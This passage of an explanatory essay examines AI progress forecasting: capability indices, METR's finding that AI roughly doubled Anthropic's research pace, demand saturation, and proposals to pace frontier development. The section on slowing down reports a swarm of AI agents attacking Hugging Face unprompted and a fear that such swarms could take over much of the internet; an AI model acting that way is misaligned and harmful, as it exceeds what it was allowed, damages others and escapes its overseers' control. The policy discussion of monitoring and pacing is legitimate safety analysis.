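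The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale. Scores from models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one link the two, so the harder tests can measure progress as models approach the maximum score on the easier ones. But a point on the index has no everyday meaning, so the 154 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored in November 2025 is useful only for comparison with other models.

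Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It later compared four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of faster progress in three of them, including the index and METR's horizon. For each of those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data aren't enough to determine a growth rate.

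### How much AI is speeding up its own development

None of these charts shows what causes the trend. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from August to October 2026, including results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

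METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, Anthropic would have been only 10 to 20% faster than before without that help.

The estimate has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look better by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying the material could help other developers, so outsiders must take much of the conclusion on trust. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed with many of the findings but said it was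 hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Estimates of the speed-up depend on whether they include unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which left out the newest internal models, was a 1.7-fold speed-up. Zvi also mentions that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3-fold for the year.

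Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had analysed this problem in July, when Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with the researchers then held up by their other work. Or it might have made coding only somewhat faster, with the extra code valuable enough to write. The amount of code alone isn't enough to determine which is true, or how much faster the research went.

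In Ord's equation, progress accelerates if better technology helps research by more than the problems get harder. The speed-up at Anthropic suggests that AI's help outweighed the growing difficulty there over this one year. That isn't enough to show that r is above 1, because a useful new tool can also raise the pace once without making it keep rising. METR saw no obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion.

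### Computing power, algorithms and cost

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the growth in models' ability in recent years. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer.

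Kaplan also compared pretraining with the finished models' abilities. The pretraining loss in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. According to Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures this loss on its own internal code, which the models have not seen in training. The last column shows Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

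| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but scored lower than both reasoning models. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, the score also rose, from 130 to 140, with almost no change in loss. Judged by pretraining alone, progress would have seemed to plateau in the years when METR's horizon was growing fastest.

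Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which new algorithms work, so it can limit progress even when the final training run is fairly small. Progress in algorithms therefore depends partly on computing power, and a forecaster can't simply multiply the two growth rates together as if they were independent.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas emphasise that each unit of AI progress is costing more. This is compatible with Kaplan's figures, because better algorithms make it cheaper to reach last year's level even if the next advance costs more than the last. Chips followed the same pattern for decades, and their density kept doubling because the industry kept paying for more research.

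The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, gives a rough idea of what algorithmic progress costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes a person about 16 hours, or about $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that don't work. Doubling the speed takes about 70 such gains, so it would cost about $175,000 at that rate.

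METR used the contest to test a newer measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. Unlike a test score, the measure has no maximum. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons of between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that could be confirmed, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The test was hard because the volunteers had already found the easier improvements, and it covered only one kind of research. But it suggests that in mid-2026 AI saved money mainly on small advances, and that people could still make larger ones more cheaply.

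## Whether AI progress could slow because AI is good enough

Benchmarks measure what AI can do, but a forecaster also needs to know whether anyone will pay for it to do more. Applied to AI, Brooks's explanation of the iPod becomes an argument with three premises:

1. A technology stops improving quickly once its buyers have enough.
2. Some level of AI ability is enough.
3. AI is close to that level.

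The first premise is only sometimes true. When experts reviewed Christensen's examples, they found that at most about a third of the products that had clearly been improving had become better than customers needed. Competition can also keep firms improving a product that already satisfies nearly everyone. Whether the other two premises are true depends on what people use AI for.

### What became of the "isolated event"

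In 2017 Brooks had a different reason for doubting forecasts of AI. He wrote in MIT Technology Review that deep learning was an isolated event, which would mean there was no steady trend to extend. Less than three months later, on 1 January 2018, he published a list of predictions that he promised to review every year until 2050. One was that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027.

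In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts this prediction as a success because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, were widely accepted as the next big thing in 2023. He had also predicted that the key paper already existed, and *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design LLMs use, had appeared in June 2017. He admits he was lucky with the year and had no idea the next big thing would be LLMs.

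The timing was good, but the original prediction, reprinted in Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, was for something "beyond deep learning". LLMs are still deep learning and, as Brooks explains, use the same kind of network with many more layers. Training models to reason, which produced another large gain from 2024, also builds on those networks. Deep learning therefore looks much less like an isolated advance than it did in 2017, though Brooks is still right that no law determines when the next advance will arrive.

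His predictions about robots have held up better. He expected that until at least 2028, no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. In mid-2026 he wrote that nobody had solidly demonstrated even one of these. It is fairly easy to predict correctly that something won't happen before a certain year, but many robot makers were promising much faster progress.

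Brooks's current view of LLMs is closer to the iPod argument. In January 2026 he wrote that more training doesn't necessarily make them better, and that the useful work now is in controlling what they do. ChatGPT had once given him detailed instructions for using Apple software functions that did not exist. He expects companies to compete over ways of preventing such mistakes, which in Christensen's terms would be a shift from competing on functionality to competing on reliability.

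But models have also kept getting more capable. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, according to the website Globaia.

### Enough for what?

The computer scientist Colin Raffel makes a fuller case that AI may soon be good enough in *When will language models be good enough?* (2026). He starts from Cegłowski's story of the supersonic airliner and asks whether language models will follow the same path. He finds it hard to imagine large further benefits in the many everyday jobs they already help with. For example, someone who wants a taco recipe doesn't need a model that can solve open problems in mathematics.

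Raffel also describes how the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's model Fable to fix a simple visual bug in an app. Fable built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then fixed the bug by changing two lines. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

His other argument is about cost. He cites Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises about fivefold a year, and leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. At that rate, $10 billion would grow to $1.25 trillion in three years. As with airliners, such a slowdown would be partly due to rising cost, because many customers would take a better model at the same price. Kaplan's figures also suggest that recent progress has depended more on better algorithms than on larger training runs, so costs may not have to rise that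 fast.

Raffel's argument applies to one task at a time. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models as "jagged", meaning they perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. A model can therefore be more than good enough for recipes and still be useless for a task that looks no harder.

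#### Why the next doubling may be worth as much as the last

In the hypothetical music market, each doubling of storage was worth less than the one before, because fewer people had music libraries that were still too big to fit. But the jobs AI can't do yet may be more valuable than the ones it already does. A job that takes a person eight hours costs an employer about eight times as much as a one-hour job.

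The next table shows two invented companies. Each time task length doubles, the number of tasks halves in company A and falls by three-quarters in company B.

| Length of task | Tasks in A | Hours of work in A | Tasks in B | Hours of work in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 hours | 500 | 1,000 | 250 | 500 |
| 4 hours | 250 | 1,000 | 63 | 250 |
| 8 hours | 125 | 1,000 | 16 | 125 |

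Company A gains as much from each doubling of AI's time horizon as from the last, so it would never have a reason to stop paying for more. Company B's gain halves with each doubling, which is still a much slower decline than in the music market. Real companies probably include both kinds. The table also leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work, which may rise with the length of the job.

#### Moving on to the next need

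After a general-purpose technology satisfies one group of users, another group can start using it. Brooks gave a good example in MIT Technology Review, though to make a different point. The US government began launching GPS satellites in 1978 so that its forces could deliver munitions precisely, and nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s. GPS now also guides ships and trucks, synchronises the American electricity grid and tracks runners' routes. Its designers did not foresee most of these uses.

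AI has already moved from one use to another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He has an interest in saying so, but programming has clearly become a major use of models that most people first encountered as chatbots. A survey of chatbot users in 2023 would have missed most of that demand.

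### Signs that existing models are enough

In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that only 7% of customers on the $20-a-month ChatGPT plan had been using a reasoning model on any given day. This is the most direct test of whether people want a better model, because their subscription included one at no extra charge. Most evidently found the ordinary model good enough, or at least preferred its speed.

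But OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which could decide when to reason, and within days the share rose to 24%. So some people had stayed with the weaker model because they didn't know when to choose the better one, or didn't want to bother. Many users also complained when GPT-5 replaced the older GPT-4o, mostly because they missed its warmer manner, which benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

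Blind comparisons remove the influence of a model's name. On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings, from which anyone can work out how often one model should beat another:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between their ratings. A model that is 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time. One that is 20 points ahead should win 53%, which is about how often listeners gave the right answer in the hi-fi experiments that Reiss pooled. If each new generation beat the last by less and less on everyday questions, people would be running out of improvements they could notice. Even then, they might still prefer the newer model for harder work, or for facts that they can't check by reading the answer.

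A small gap between rivals is weaker evidence, because rivals can also be close together when all of them are improving quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best models were getting closer together and that companies were competing more on cost, reliability and usefulness, which fits Christensen's sequence. But it also describes rapid progress in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics.

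As models get cheaper, customers can choose between moving to the newest ones and getting the same performance for less. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that cost $1 would cost between 1 and 4 cents two years later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that leading performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. This is possible because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

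Raffel mentions reports that recent open-weight models, with the right software around them, are nearly as useful for programming as the best closed models of late 2025. Anyone satisfied with those has little reason to pay for a newer one. Falling prices let customers settle for a cheaper model, but many still pay for the best.

### Signs that buyers want more

Gundlach and colleagues also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. In an analysis listed by 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Anders Cairns Woodruff argues that AI has not improved by becoming less affordable. Both could be right if the best models cost more per task but are still cheap compared with the work they replace.

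Developers have so far spent the savings from better methods on better models. In ChinaTalk's early 2025 interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei said the cost of a given level of ability was falling by roughly a factor of four a year, but companies were spending more and more on training because better models were so useful. By contrast, Apple used cheaper storage to lower the price of the iPod classic after 2007.

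Richard Hanania, a political commentator, writes that people like him who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators to charts of capability. In 2026 several such indicators pointed to growing demand. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI data cited by 80,000 Hours. In August, after studying Anthropic's construction plans, Epoch AI concluded that money was unlikely to be the first constraint on growth in computing. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

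Revenue is harder to interpret. If one company's sales stopped growing, its customers might have moved to a competitor. If existing models were good enough for customers, revenue would probably level off across the industry, and customers would turn down better models when they appeared.

All these indicators mix demand for more AI with demand for better AI, and people can want the first without the second. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between new AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications, and argue that each proceeds at its own speed. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades. If so, data centre use could keep growing for years as customers learn what existing models can do.

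### Why AI developers may want more than their customers

AI companies use their own models to develop new ones. If a company spends $10 billion a year on developing AI, a model that makes this work 10% more productive is worth about $1 billion a year to it, even if no customer will pay more for the improvement. Apple had no such reason to put more storage in the iPod, because the extra storage didn't help its engineers design the next one.

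OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research considerably. Developers could therefore keep wanting better models long after most of the public has stopped noticing the improvements.

Someone still has to pay for the research. Saving $1 billion on it is worthwhile only if a company expects to earn money from the results, or if investors believe that it will.

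### How demand could still run out

People who expect saturation can reasonably reply that progress could slow even if some customers still need better AI, because, as Naik points out, somebody has to pay for every step. If most of a company's income comes from customers doing ordinary work, those customers can switch to a cheap model as soon as one meets their needs. The company must then fund the next advance from a smaller group with harder problems, just as that advance is becoming more expensive.

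Falling prices make this a practical concern. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, $40 billion of it from customers whose needs its current model already meets. A year later, competition has cut the price of that level of ability by 80%, and these customers use twice as much of it. Their spending falls to $16 billion. To keep earning $50 billion, the company would need $34 billion from everyone else, up from $10 billion.

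Flat monthly subscriptions soften the effect because a company can offer a better model at the same price, as in Adner and Levinthal's "luxurious bargains". The argument also fails if customers keep finding harder work for AI, or if demanding customers are willing to pay enough. So far, investors have covered much of the gap between AI companies' income and spending. Investors can withdraw their money much faster than millions of customers change their habits, so a slowdown caused by weak demand might be sudden.

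The third premise therefore seems true for many everyday questions but false for programming and research, where AI still fails at work that people would gladly hand over. Lack of demand is most likely to slow improvement in ordinary chatbot answers. Over the next year or two, rising costs or a deliberate decision to slow down seem more likely than lack of demand to hold back the most capable models.

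### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies could also slow progress while their customers still want more. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they wanted the government's help because each company might prefer that everyone slowed down, but would fall behind if it did so alone.

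*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower gains in capability because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now would let researchers study models that misbehave.

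The two governments that matter most were unreceptive. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese leader Xi Jinping called it a Cold War playbook.

#### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants limits even for AI that shares human aims perfectly, because people could still lose control of AI far beyond their understanding. The first limit would depend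 mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI also said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it said hurt its competitive position.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Perplexity is a questionable choice because, by Kaplan's figures, a limit on text prediction would have missed nearly all of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out larger gaps in the proposal, which doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

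#### Anthropic's delay

The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would include risk assessments, independent testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still opposes stopping development altogether. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor, and regulators could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

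Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker version. It will wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research into more capable ones. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees from capability research to safety work. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

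These measures would have different effects on a chart:

- **A single delay** moves the curve to the right without making it less steep. If Anthropic's time horizon doubles every 89 to 196 days, a six-week delay leaves it 14 to 28% shorter on any given date than it would have been.
- **A wait after every model** makes the curve less steep. If a new generation takes six months and the rule adds three, growth on a logarithmic scale slows by a third. The real effect would be smaller, because people could carry on working during the wait.
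- **A cap on capability** flattens the curve until someone raises the cap.

Critics doubt that Anthropic is giving up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month, and it had released new models in September and November as usual. The blog accepts that the company probably did delay something, since a false statement to investors could bring legal trouble. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but investors hardly treated it as a serious setback.

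Zvi's more basic objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Anthropic's safety practices are still far too weak to justify speeding up its rivals. Anthropic hopes that by leading the field it can persuade them to copy those practices, but its lead also pushes them to build powerful AI sooner.

An agreement to slow AI progress would be harder to keep than the American ban on supersonic flight, which applied to aircraft that airlines were already reluctant to buy. Demand for better AI is strong, so companies and countries would be under constant pressure to break the agreement or stay out of it.

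### Telling the causes apart

If AI progress slowed, two measures discussed by METR (2026) would help identify why. The first is the score a model reaches with as much spending as is useful, which tracks the best available ability. The second is the minimum spending needed to reach a fixed score, which tracks the price of existing ability.

| Cause of slowing | Best score, with ample spending | Cost of a fixed score | Other signs |
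|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers have enough | Rises more slowly as companies cut research | Keeps falling | Customers ignore a better model at the same price |
| Rising cost | Rises only with much larger budgets | Usually keeps falling | Customers save the best model for their most valuable work, and investors hesitate |
| Technical limit | Stalls even with larger budgets | May keep falling | Several companies try different methods and stall at about the same level |
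| Maximum of the test | Stalls near 100% | Keeps falling | Harder tests still show progress |
| Deliberate limit | Stalls at or below an agreed level | Keeps falling | Companies outside the agreement keep improving, and progress resumes when the limit rises |

The cost of reaching a fixed score could fall in every row, so cheaper AI is weak evidence about whether the best models will keep improving. Customers' reactions to a better model are stronger evidence, if it sells at a similar price and people know when to use it.

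A deliberate limit would be the hardest to recognise from outside. A company with technical problems could describe the delay as caution, and a company holding back a much better model would appear to have stalled. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know what the company's unreleased models can do. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators with much the same access as employees. They could find out, but they could help forecasters only if the company let them publish their findings.
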